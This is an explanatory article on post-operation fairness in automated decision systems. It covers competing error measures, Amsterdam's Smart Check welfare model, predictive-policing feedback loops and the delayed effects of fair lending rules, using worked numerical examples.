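# Post-operation fairness: measuring and correcting the long-run outcomes of automated decisions

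## What is post-operation fairness?

Post-operation fairness concerns how the benefits and burdens of an automated system's decisions fall on different social groups, income levels and regions once an organisation has put the system to use. The term comes from a 2024 benchmark for language models in electricity dispatch, but the problem is older and much wider. Lenders, welfare offices, tax authorities, courts, schools and hospitals all use formulas or models to sort people, and any of them can treat applicants alike on paper and still leave one group worse off. The surrounding field is called algorithmic fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, that label covers the ordinary idea of fairness, and the arguments about it, where machine learning is involved, rather than a special moral notion.

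### From data to outcome

Suppose a woman applies for a loan to buy a delivery van. The lender collects data on her income, debts and past payments. A model trained on earlier borrowers uses this data to estimate her chance of repaying, expressed as a score of 640. The lender's threshold is 650, and applicants who fall just short are referred to a loan officer. The officer reads her file, notices a new contract that isn't in the data, and approves the loan at a higher interest rate. Two years later, she has either repaid the loan or defaulted, and her business has grown or closed.

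The decision system consists of the model, threshold, rules and loan officer. The outcome is what happens to the applicant as a result of the decision, such as repaying the loan or getting a mark on her credit record. Testing only the model's score is not enough, because two lenders with the same model can produce different results if they set different thresholds or if one employs stricter loan officers.

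A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions or outcomes, whatever its cause, so the term does not imply wrongdoing. A base rate is the share of a group that actually has the property the model predicts, such as repaying a loan.

### The definition in ElecBench

Electricity dispatch is the continuous work of matching power supply to demand, which in a shortage includes choosing whom to cut off. *ElecBench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a test for large language models that might help with this work. It scored eight models on six qualities, including fairness, which it divides by stage. Pre-operation fairness means that every participant, large or small, has a fair chance to take part in the power system. In-process fairness means that operators enforce the rules consistently and without favour. Post-operation fairness means the "equitable distribution of benefits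 and burdens" across stakeholder groups, regions and socioeconomic backgrounds once a decision has taken effect.

An operator can treat everyone equally during operation and still produce unfair outcomes afterwards. Suppose a shortage forces rotating power cuts and every district loses two hours, as the rota prescribes. The operator has favoured nobody, but two hours without power in January will do far more harm in a district of old flats with electric heaters than in one of well-insulated houses. Zhou and colleagues' definition includes addressing outcomes as well as assessing them, with the aim of correcting imbalances over the long term, so an operator who only measures the gap meets only part of it.

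The test is more modest than the definition. One sample fairness question, from the pre-operation stage, is whether dispatch centres should prioritise hospitals in affluent areas over those in less affluent ones during an emergency. GPT-4 answered that they should not, and that priority should depend on factors such as the severity of the emergency and the potential loss of life. Two GPT-4 models graded such answers by comparing each with a standard answer, and a human decided when the two grades differed too much. In *ElecBench*, a set of conference slides on the same benchmark, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) count 1,371 questions, all true-or-false, multiple-choice or short-answer.

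On ElecBench, GAIA-70B, a model built for power dispatch, scored a perfect 10 for post-operation fairness on questions about restarting a grid after a blackout and 7.3 on questions about dispatch. No household lost or regained electricity because of its answers, so there was no distribution of burdens to examine. A high score is evidence that a model can state an acceptable principle, but a question-and-answer test cannot establish whether the same model, wired into a control room, would leave poorer districts without power for longer. ElecBench's definition of post-operation fairness is therefore more useful than its scores. Newer tests come somewhat closer to measuring outcomes. In the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a program checks the consequences of an AI agent's actions, whereas older tests grade its written answers. But those consequences are calculated, and someone would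 still have to record which customers bore them.

### Four ways to count

We measure a distribution by counting people, usually by comparing what a system predicted about them with what was true. In an invented example, a welfare office uses a model to flag applications for investigation, then checks every application, flagged or not, to learn which ones contained an error. Lending would be an awkward example because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The welfare office has two groups of 100 applicants with different base rates. Half of group A's applications contain an error, compared with a fifth of group B's.

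| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applications with a real error | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, with a real error | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged, with no error | 10 | 16 |
| Selection rate | 50% (50 of 100) | 32% (32 of 100) |
| False positive rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 20% (16 of 80) |
| False discovery rate | 20% (10 of 50) | 50% (16 of 32) |
| False positive share | 10% (10 of 100) | 16% (16 of 100) |

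The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags for investigation. Researchers call equal selection rates across groups statistical parity or demographic parity. A false positive is a person who is flagged despite having submitted a correct application. The false positive rate is the share of people with correct applications who are flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whose applications were correct. The false positive share is the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged. These are the definitions in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which found that the same model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the false positive rate and Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate.

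The invented office has the same problem. Its director can truthfully say that a blameless applicant has a 20% risk of being flagged in either group. A member of group B can reply, just as truthfully, that half of all flags in that group are wrong, compared with one in five in group A. People in group A may object that the office investigates half of them.

### Why the measures cannot all agree

Better training of the model would not end this quarrel. Write *p* for a group's base rate and *f* for its false positive rate. People with correct applications make up a share 1 − *p* of the group, and the system wrongly flags a fraction *f* of them, so

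false positive share = *f* × (1 − *p*).

The false positive share is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for group A and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for group B. If two groups have different base rates and the same nonzero *f*, their false positive shares must differ. All four measures can match only if the system never flags a blameless person. Even then, equal selection rates would require the office to flag, for example, all 20 of the errors in group B but only 20 of the 50 in group A.

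The clash between the false positive rate and the false discovery rate involves one more quantity, the detection rate *t*, which is the share of real errors that the system flags. It is 80% in both groups. For each correct flag, the number of wrong ones is

*f* × (1 − *p*) / (*t* × *p*).

This comes to 0.25 in group A and 1 in group B. When *f* and *t* are the same in both groups, the group with the lower base rate always has the higher false discovery rate. The office could equalise both measures by getting worse at detecting errors in group A. If it caught only 10 of the 50 errors there and still flagged 10 people wrongly, both groups would have a false positive rate of 20% and a false discovery rate of 50%.

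When base rates differ, a system can't close every gap completely, but a bad system can still improve on every measure. If the office had begun by wrongly flagging 64 of the 80 blameless people in group B, reducing that number to 16 would have narrowed all four gaps at once. Some accounts therefore overstate the result, such as Lighthouse Reports' claim that, where base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" increase the gap on some other measure.

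The same tension arose in a 2016 public dispute over COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants in US courts will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. But Narayanan (2025) points out in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that COMPAS satisfies other criteria, including calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Calibration may be incompatible with equal error rates. Choosing among the measures therefore requires a judgment, which no formula provides, about which kind of mistake matters most and to whom.

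### Equal decisions, unequal outcomes

All four measures deal with decisions and the mistakes in them, but not with what happens to people afterwards. A system has parity in decisions if it decides in favour of each group at the same rate, and parity in outcomes if the groups fare equally well as a result.

Suppose the lender approves 60 of 100 applicants in each of two groups, for the same amount at the same interest rate. Most borrowers in the first group have savings or family money to fall back on, but few in the second do. A bad winter then cuts everyone's earnings, leaving 6 borrowers in the first group and 18 in the second with a default on their record. An audit of approvals would find nothing wrong, because the approval rates are identical.

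Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, describe the same mechanism: a wealthy borrower whose investment fails may have other income with which to repay the bank. They also use it to make a point they credit to the philosopher Benjamin Eidelson, that removing errors does not guarantee fairness either. A bank that lent only to the wealthy would be highly accurate, since nearly all its borrowers would repay, but people born into poorer families would never get the chance to invest. This is a weakness of error-based criteria such as equalised odds, which requires qualified people to have the same chance of a favourable decision in every group, and requires the same across groups for unqualified people. The invented welfare office meets the equivalent condition, because its detection and false positive rates are equal across groups.

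In much of the technical literature, "outcome" means little more than the decision itself, so a claim of fair outcomes may rest on approval rates alone. Schwöbel and Remmers, for example, list demographic parity among "outcome-based" criteria, in contrast to procedural ones such as leaving race or gender out of the data, but its formula contains only the decision and the group.

The same decision also does not benefit everyone equally. Narayanan gives the example of a college that predicts which students will drop out and offers them help. One student is struggling with the coursework, and another plans to leave and start a company. The college offers both counselling, but only the struggling student has much use for it. When benefits vary like this, counting yes and no decisions misses the differences, so researchers sometimes use inequality indices, which summarise the whole distribution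 of benefits in one number.

### Narayanan's objection

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, thinks much of this measurement wrongly starts from the algorithm. He sees fairness as a property of the institution that makes the decisions, together with the people it decides about and the society around them. He considers it "effectively a category error" to call an algorithm fair because of its statistical properties, since those properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people.

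His most telling example comes from Kentucky, where courts introduced a risk assessment to guide release before trial. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants did. Megan Stevenson, whose study he quotes, traced the difference to judges in mostly white rural counties, who relaxed their bail practice more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, white and Black defendants saw similar increases in release. An audit of the score alone would not have revealed this pattern.

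Choosing a risk threshold for detention raises a different problem. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short detention so harmful that, Stevenson and Mayson concluded, no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. Equalizing error rates across races would not address that objection.

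The definitions also miss some harms because they apply to one system at a time. Vendors of hiring software advertise their bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent test of whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool scored the same recording much higher when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers use such screening mainly for retail and call-centre jobs, so lower-paid workers bear the indignity of performing for a machine. Comparing men with women in a single applicant pool would not reveal that burden.

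Narayanan himself supplies part of the reply. He and his co-authors regard equal error rates as a meaningful measure, but they call all such measures "at best diagnostics", warnings that the larger system may discriminate. Such warnings have sometimes been enough to prompt action. Amazon scrapped a gender-biased résumé screener, and police in the UK changed a risk tool amid concern that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. Narayanan considers such cases rare and attributes them to public scrutiny and legal pressure. In Amsterdam, though, the city's own check found bias in its welfare model during a trial run that had no consequences for applicants. *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, pairs Narayanan's essay with a chapter by Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who considers fair algorithms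 a morally important aim even though no AI system can be absolutely fair.

The Kentucky case also gives some support to the other side. The racial gap came to light through a group measure, a comparison of how white and Black defendants fared in real decisions after the courts had begun using the tool. Narayanan's objection is strong against tests of a model on its own but seems much weaker against counts of what the whole decision system did. Still, a court cannot tell from a statewide gap that largely disappears within counties whether to change the score, the bail rules or the habits of its judges.

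## Why is a fairness test before launch not enough?

A test before launch measures a model on past cases, and later applicants may be different. Staff may also use the scores in unexpected ways, as judges in Kentucky did when they drifted away from their risk tool's recommendations. In time, the system's own decisions begin to shape the data it learns from. Rotterdam and the French social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that they had never checked their models for bias. Amsterdam's welfare office tested its model with unusual care, but its results still reversed once the model was in use.

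### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. That year a scandal broke over a national algorithm that had helped the government wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and be right more often about those it did investigate. Its investigators can demand bank records and visit homes. More than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

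The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The designers also tried to avoid stand-ins for these, such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged any that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third decided on the benefit.

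The city judged fairness by the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations are a burden every group should bear equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because, in its view, that rate measured how efficient the flags were rather than how they affected vulnerable groups. A council of benefit recipients and advocates objected to the whole project, calling it "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city dropped some variables, including age, but continued the project.

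In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often than Dutch ones, men 14% more often than women, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

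### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Kamiran and Calders had developed this method, called reweighting, to remove discrimination from training data without altering anybody's label. In Amsterdam the label was whether a case had been worth investigating. The weight of a case is

weight = (group's share of all cases × label's share of all cases) / share of cases with both that group and that label.

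The top line is the share expected if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom line is the actual share. Suppose an office has done 1,000 investigations, 600 of Western applicants and 400 of non-Western applicants, and half of the investigations found a problem.

| | Actual cases | Expected cases | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, no problem | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
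| Non-Western, problem found | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

In the raw data, investigators found a problem in 40% of Western cases and 65% of non-Western ones. The weights bring both figures to 50%, so the model is less likely to treat features common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. Amsterdam's weights likewise gave more influence to Western cases with a problem and non-Western cases without one, and less to the other two groups. Afterwards, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

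Reweighting, though, equalises how often the training data shows a problem in each group, which pushes the model towards equal selection rates rather than directly towards the city's chosen measure. Selection rates and false positive shares can both look balanced in one set of applicants, but in the next set only one of them may be balanced.

Reweighting also has a downside, which depends on the data. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a medical setting in which a model predicts who has a condition. When a minority group had the condition more often than the majority (13.5% against 10%), reweighting raised the share of the group's cases that the model missed by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. Roughly three-quarters of the apparent gain in fairness came from doing worse for this group rather than better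 for the other. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the harm could not be seen from it. The simulation used synthetic data with correct labels, which Amsterdam did not have, and a missed case in Amsterdam means an applicant who escapes investigation rather than a patient who goes untreated.

Amsterdam's model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the city's correction, which reweighted by nationality, widened that gap. The city had not checked for this. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a similar risk, that balancing the totals for migrants could leave migrant women worse off without anyone noticing.

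### The live pilot

Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August 2023, although the city's own pages give an April start. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of both patterns in the first test. It also sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and was barely better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate.

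The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports worked from the city's counts and published them, which makes its version easier to check. The accounts also disagree about whether there was a baseline for comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process, leaving nothing to compare it with.

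Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023. The project team had wanted to test for about another year, but its manager accepted that the city could not be sure the model wasn't discriminating. The work had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

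### Why did the bias reverse?

The training data may be one cause. The model learned from cases that staff had already chosen to investigate, and more than half of them were labelled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the wider population. A model trained on such a high share of problem cases will flag too many people when problems are rare.

That explains the number of flags better than it explains the reversal. For the original model, Lighthouse Reports found a false positive share of 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch applicants, and false positive rates of 43.9% and 25.9%. Since the share equals the rate multiplied by (1 − base rate), the base rates in that data must have been about 60% and 47%. If reweighting had equalised the two shares at those base rates, the false positive rate would still have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants.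 If problems had then become rare in both groups, the share would have come close to the rate, and non-Dutch applicants would again have been wrongly flagged more often. The pilot found the opposite. Either the base rates shifted by different amounts, or the model's error rates changed between the groups, perhaps because different kinds of people were applying. The test applications dated from 2021 and early 2022, more than a year before the pilot.

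The labels are another possible cause, since the city admitted that they were open to interpretation. An application counts as wrongly flagged when an employee decides that it did not deserve investigation. If employees judge women's files more leniently, the measured bias against women rises even though the model's scores stay the same. The pilot showed the same pattern as the caseworkers, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals, which is some evidence for this explanation. But the pattern would also appear if those applicants more often sent in files that look odd but turn out to be correct.

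Lighthouse Reports thinks the 0.56 threshold was too low for live applications, and that raising it would have fixed the excess of flags. Raising it would not necessarily have closed the gaps between groups, because a higher threshold removes flags from more women than men only if more women than men score just above the old threshold.

Chance could also have played a part. Suppose the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 120 of the men, or 15%. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 146 wrongly flagged. If the model treated the sexes alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about once in 13 trials. The same 22% gap would be much harder to attribute to chance if there were twice as many wrongful flags. It would be easier to attribute to chance in smaller groups, such as applicants of non-Western nationality.

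Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals broken down by each of eight characteristics separately. With those totals, one can test whether the gap between men and women is larger than chance would produce, but not determine how migrant women fared, which features produced the flags, or whether investigators mislabelled particular files. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test data. Separating a change in the applicants from a change in the labelling would require the individual files, and staff who did not know the model's score would need to review a sample of them again.

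### When patrols follow recorded crime

Amsterdam shelved Smart Check without retraining it on the cases it had selected. A system that does learn from its own decisions can create a feedback loop, in which those decisions alter the data or the people that later decisions depend on. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proves that this can happen when police patrol where crime has been recorded and record crime where they patrol.

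Their model is an urn containing balls of two colours, one for neighbourhood A and one for B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighbourhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The balls represent the crime record, and the mix of colours determines how likely each neighbourhood is to get the next patrol.

In a simplified example, two neighbourhoods have equal crime, each starts with one ball in the urn, and every patrol finds something. The first patrol is equally likely to go to A or B. If it goes to A, the urn then holds two A balls and one B ball, so A has a two in three chance on the second day and, if it is drawn again, a three in four chance on the third. The probability that all three patrols go to A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the same holds for B. So all three patrols go to the same neighbourhood in half of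 such cities, twice as many as if each patrol were decided by a fair coin toss.

In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a random value. Ensign and colleagues show that this value follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If A and B start with one ball each, every split is equally likely. If a city starts with 60 A balls and 40 B balls because its police used to patrol A more heavily, A's share will usually end up within about five percentage points of 60%. Further patrols never correct this imbalance, even though crime is equal in the two places.

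If the true rates differ even slightly, the urn runs to an extreme. Suppose that patrols find crime on 11% of visits to A and 10% of visits to B. When A receives a share *s* of the patrols, its share of the new records is

0.11*s* / (0.11*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*)),

which is larger than *s* unless one neighbourhood already has every patrol. A's share keeps creeping up, and in the limit all patrols go there. The table shows the same pull in a simplified version, where a city divides 1,000 patrols a year according to the previous year's records alone and starts from an even split.

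| Year | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | 524 | 476 | 58 | 48 |
| 3 | 548 | 452 | 60 | 45 |
| 10 | 702 | 298 | 77 | 30 |
| 25 | 908 | 92 | 100 | 9 |

By year 25 the records show about eleven times as much crime in A as in B, although the real difference is a tenth. The original urn moves far more slowly because it keeps every old record, so each new one counts for less. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, it would typically need more than three trillion recorded crimes for A to reach a 90% share. The speed depends heavily on how quickly a system discards old data, so a real city with similar crime rates might never get close to the end point that the proof establishes.

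Residents also report crimes themselves, which weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. If they report 55 crimes a year in A and 50 in B, and the city adds these reports to the crimes its patrols find, A's share in the yearly version settles at about 54.7%, above its true share of crime, 52.4%.

Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the records before they reach the prediction system. The police discard each newly discovered crime with a probability equal to that neighbourhood's share of patrols. A then adds balls at the rate *s* × 0.11 × (1 − *s*), and B at the rate (1 − *s*) × 0.10 × *s*. Both rates contain *s*(1 − *s*), so the new records arrive in the ratio 11 to 10 however the police divide their time, and A's share settles at the correct 52.4%. With equal crime rates of 10% and patrols split 600 to 400, the police would find 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, and keep about 24 from each.

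The method discards more than half of those 100 records. It also requires accurate patrol logs and at least occasional visits to both places. The urn model assumes that patrols do not deter crime and that officers are equally observant everywhere. If officers stop more people per visit in A, the filtered record will still exaggerate A's crime.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

Decisions can alter more than police records. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and sorts the feedback loops in them by the part of the decision process that the decision affects.

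| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that misunderstands them, so later training data comes from native speakers |
| Individual | What a person is really like | A news recommender shifts its readers' opinions |
| Feature | The recorded data about a person | A video site measures viewing time, which depends on the videos it suggested |
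| ML model | The data used for retraining | An employer learns about the skills only of the people it hired |
| Outcome | The result itself | A lender charges a risky borrower more interest, which makes default more likely |

The policing urn is an ML model loop. Several loops can run at once. For example, a loan can change the borrower's score, their chance of repaying and the lender's future training data. People may also react deliberately, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. Students may respond to a college's published admission rule by studying harder, which changes the students themselves, or by only practising the entrance test, which changes their recorded data.

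A feedback loop can worsen a disparity or correct an error. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform that recommends one item to 1,000 users in two groups. In one version, users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from whichever group was already larger. The group with less interest in the item shrank from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed at that size. In another version, the platform began by underestimating one group's interest. Users' clicks kept providing accurate information, and the error disappeared over 50,000 steps. A policing system gets no such correction from a neighbourhood that police do not patrol.

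### Loops in deployed systems

Individual links in these loops exist in real systems. Lenders never see whether the people they refuse would have repaid, and Amsterdam's training data came only from people staff had singled out. Speech recognition products have served non-native speakers worse. But these examples don't show a complete loop. Pagan and colleagues say that those speakers can stop using the products as a result, but not that anyone has measured this, and their evidence on how bias grows or shrinks over many rounds comes from simulation. In *Closing the Loop*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers have also tested proposed long-term remedies in simulations built on ad hoc assumptions, which makes the results hard to compare.

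The closest example from a system in use is PredPol, a commercial crime prediction system. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, cites an investigation which found that PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A runaway feedback loop would produce that pattern, but biased crime records would also produce it on the system's first day, before any loop could form. Distinguishing the two would require patrol logs from several rounds of retraining and a measure of crime that does not depend on where police patrol, such as a victim survey.

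## How do decisions change the groups they are made about?

In the policing urn, the record changes but the amount of crime in the two neighbourhoods does not. A loan also changes the borrower, whose credit score rises after repayment and falls after a default, so a rule that gives a group more loans can leave that group worse off. Researchers call the effect of today's decisions on a group's later circumstances delayed impact.

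### A one-step model of lending

*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) follows two groups through a single round of lending. Each group has a score distribution, meaning the share of its members at each credit score, and members with higher scores are more likely to repay. The lender sets a score threshold, which determines a group's selection rate, or the share of its members who get a loan.

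In their simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default removes 150. If a borrower repays with probability *q*, the expected change is

75*q* − 150(1 − *q*) = 225*q* − 150,

which is positive only when *q* is above 2/3. The lender has its own break-even point. Suppose it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $400 on a default, a ratio that Liu and colleagues also use. Its expected profit is

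100*q* − 400(1 − *q*) = 500*q* − 400,

which is positive only when *q* is above 0.8. An applicant with a 75% chance of repaying would therefore gain from a loan, on average, but the lender would lose money on it.

The table applies these formulas to an invented group A of 100 applicants. The last column gives the average change across the whole group if the lender approves everyone in that row and the rows above it. Refused applicants count as zero, because Liu and colleagues assume that a refusal doesn't change scores on average.

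| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Expected score change per loan | Lender's expected profit per loan | Average change in group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 10 | +66 | +$80 | +6.6 |
| 84% | 10 | +39 | +$20 | +10.5 |
| 72% | 10 | +12 | −$40 | +11.7 |
| 60% | 20 | −15 | −$100 | +8.7 |
| 48% | 50 | −42 | −$160 | −12.3 |

Plotting the last column against the selection rate gives what Liu and colleagues call the outcome curve. The curve rises as long as each extra borrower has a better than 2/3 chance of repaying, then falls. A lender that only wants profit approves 20% of the group, which raises the average score by 10.5 points. The average score rises most when the lender approves 30%, and any rate between 20% and 38% raises it by more than 10.5 points. Between 38% and about 71%, the average score rises by less than it would with no fairness rule (relative harm). Above about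 71%, it falls (active harm).

The profit-seeking lender stops short of the peak because it requires a higher chance of repayment than borrowers need to gain points on average. Liu and colleagues assume this because a bank loses the whole sum in a default but earns only interest on a repaid loan. Under this assumption, they prove that profit-seeking alone never causes active harm. The assumption would fail if the lender could seize the borrower's van and so lost no more on a default than it earned on a repayment. It would then lend to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying, and borrowers with a chance between 50% and 67% would lose points on average, even without a fairness rule.

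### What a parity rule does to group A

A second group, B, is wealthier. Half its applicants have a 96% chance of repaying, 30% have an 84% chance and 20% have a 60% chance. Without a parity rule, the lender approves 80% of group B and 20% of group A. With one, it must approve the same share of both groups, and it picks the most profitable common rate, which depends on how large group B is.

| Applicants in group B | Common approval rate | Average change in group A | Result for group A |
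|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | +11.7 | Better than with no rule |
| 700 | 50% | +8.7 | Relative harm |
| 900 | 80% | −3.9 | Active harm |

With 900 applicants in group B, raising the common rate from 50% to 51% adds nine group B loans worth $20 each and one group A loan that loses $160. The lender gains $20, so it keeps raising the rate until it has approved 80% of both groups. With 700 applicants, the same step would bring in only $140 and lose $160, so the lender stops at 50%. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's usual rate would lower the disadvantaged group's scores, a parity rule causes active harm whenever that group is a small enough share of the population.

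At the 80% rate, 60 people in group A get loans that the lender would otherwise have refused. About 34 of them repay and gain 75 points each, and about 26 default and lose 150. So most of the new borrowers benefit even though the group's average falls. The ten applicants with a 72% chance of repaying gain 12 points on average, and those with a 48% chance lose 42. The lender's profit drops from $42,400 to $35,200.

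Parity leaves group B worse off even where it helps group A most. When the groups are equal in size, group A receives 10 more loans and group B receives 50 fewer, all of which would have gone to people with at least an 84% chance of repaying. Group B's average gain shrinks from 44.7 points to 19.8.

A different rule, equal opportunity, requires the lender to approve the same share of each group's eventual repayers. With 900 applicants in group B, the most profitable way to comply is to approve 50% of group A and about 55% of group B. Group A's average then rises by 8.7 points instead of falling by 3.9. But Liu and colleagues found settings where equal opportunity causes harm and parity does not, and others where it gives the disadvantaged group fewer loans than a lender with no rule would.

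They also ran the model on a sample of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, using the recorded repayment rates of white and Black borrowers. Parity lowered the expected average score of the Black group when a default cost the lender four times what it earned on a repaid loan, but not when the ratio was ten to one. At the higher ratio, the lender lends only to people with at least a 91% chance of repaying. It therefore turns away many who would have gained from a loan, and they are the first people a looser rule would approve. Similarly, if the lender thinks group A's applicants are riskier than they are, it lends them too little to begin with, which leaves more room for a fairness rule to help.

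### Performative prediction

Lending is one case of a wider problem. Standard machine learning treats the population as fixed while a model learns to predict it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, instead let the population depend on the model in use. A prediction can then make itself wrong. For example, a forecast of light traffic can draw enough drivers to the road to congest it. Sometimes this effect is intended, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that the purpose of predicting an illness may be to prevent it.

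A prediction can also help make itself true, as when a lender charges risky borrowers more interest and so causes some of the defaults. Suppose the actual default rate is always 10% plus half the predicted rate. If the lender predicts a rate of 30%, the actual rate is 25%. It retrains its model on that result and predicts 25%, and the actual rate falls to 22.5%. As it keeps retraining, the predicted and actual rates both approach 20%. Perdomo and colleagues call this point performatively stable, because retraining the model on the data it has produced no longer changes it.

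The stable prediction of 20% isn't necessarily a good result. A lender that predicted 10% would charge less and see only 15% default. Its forecast would be wrong, but more of its borrowers would repay. The lender couldn't learn this from data collected while predicting 20%, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers. Retraining also doesn't always reach a stable point. It does here because each extra percentage point in the prediction raises the default rate by only half a point, so each round of retraining halves the distance to 20%. If each extra point raised the default rate by more than one point, retraining would move the predictions further and further from the stable point.

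Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts:

error after launch = error on the current population + change in error caused by the shift in the population.

A company can reduce its prediction error by learning more about how people behave, or by steering them, which means pushing them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Steering can make a lender's predictions more accurate while its borrowers' prospects get worse.

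### When a fairer rule also benefits the lender

Lenders usually see fairness as a cost, and on past data it generally is one. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether this is still true after the decisions have changed the applicants. They adapt Liu and colleagues' lending model and compare policies that give fairness a weight from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only fairness counts. Each policy is the best available on past data for its weight. They then test each policy on the population it has produced. A policy is a poor choice for everyone if, on that population, a fairer one does at least as well for both the lender and the borrowers, and better for one of them.

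Suppose an applicant has exactly an 80% chance of repaying a first loan, which earns the lender nothing on average, and repaying it would raise that chance to 88%. A second loan would then have an expected profit of $40. If the applicant defaulted, the lender would refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore creates an expected later profit of 0.8 × $40 = $32. If the lender had refused the first loan, the applicant's chance of repaying would still be 80%, and a later loan would earn nothing on average. By lending to people slightly below its break-even point, the lender gains better customers for later loans.

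Valdrighi and colleagues compare the lender's results only after the scores have changed, so they leave out the cost of the first loans. That cost is small near the break-even point. An applicant with a 78% chance of repaying costs the lender $10 on the first loan, and if repayment raises the chance to 86%, the expected profit on the second is about $23. At 70%, the first loan costs $50, and an applicant who rises to 78% is still unprofitable. The argument supports a threshold somewhat below the lender's usual one, but it weakens quickly as the threshold drops.

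The result also depends on the definition of fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues' Rawlsian definition, named after the philosopher John Rawls, measures fairness only by the burden on the worse-off group, such as its refusal rate. Giving more weight to reducing this burden never lowers any group's approval rate. Therefore, if lending to a break-even applicant from the disadvantaged group leaves that person, on average, less costly to the lender than a refusal would, some fairer policy is better in every respect than one that ignores fairness.

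The egalitarian version tries to close the gap between the groups. A lender can do this partly by refusing more people in the better-off group, though they are often good customers. The lender's gain in the disadvantaged group must then exceed its loss in the better-off group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the better-off one.

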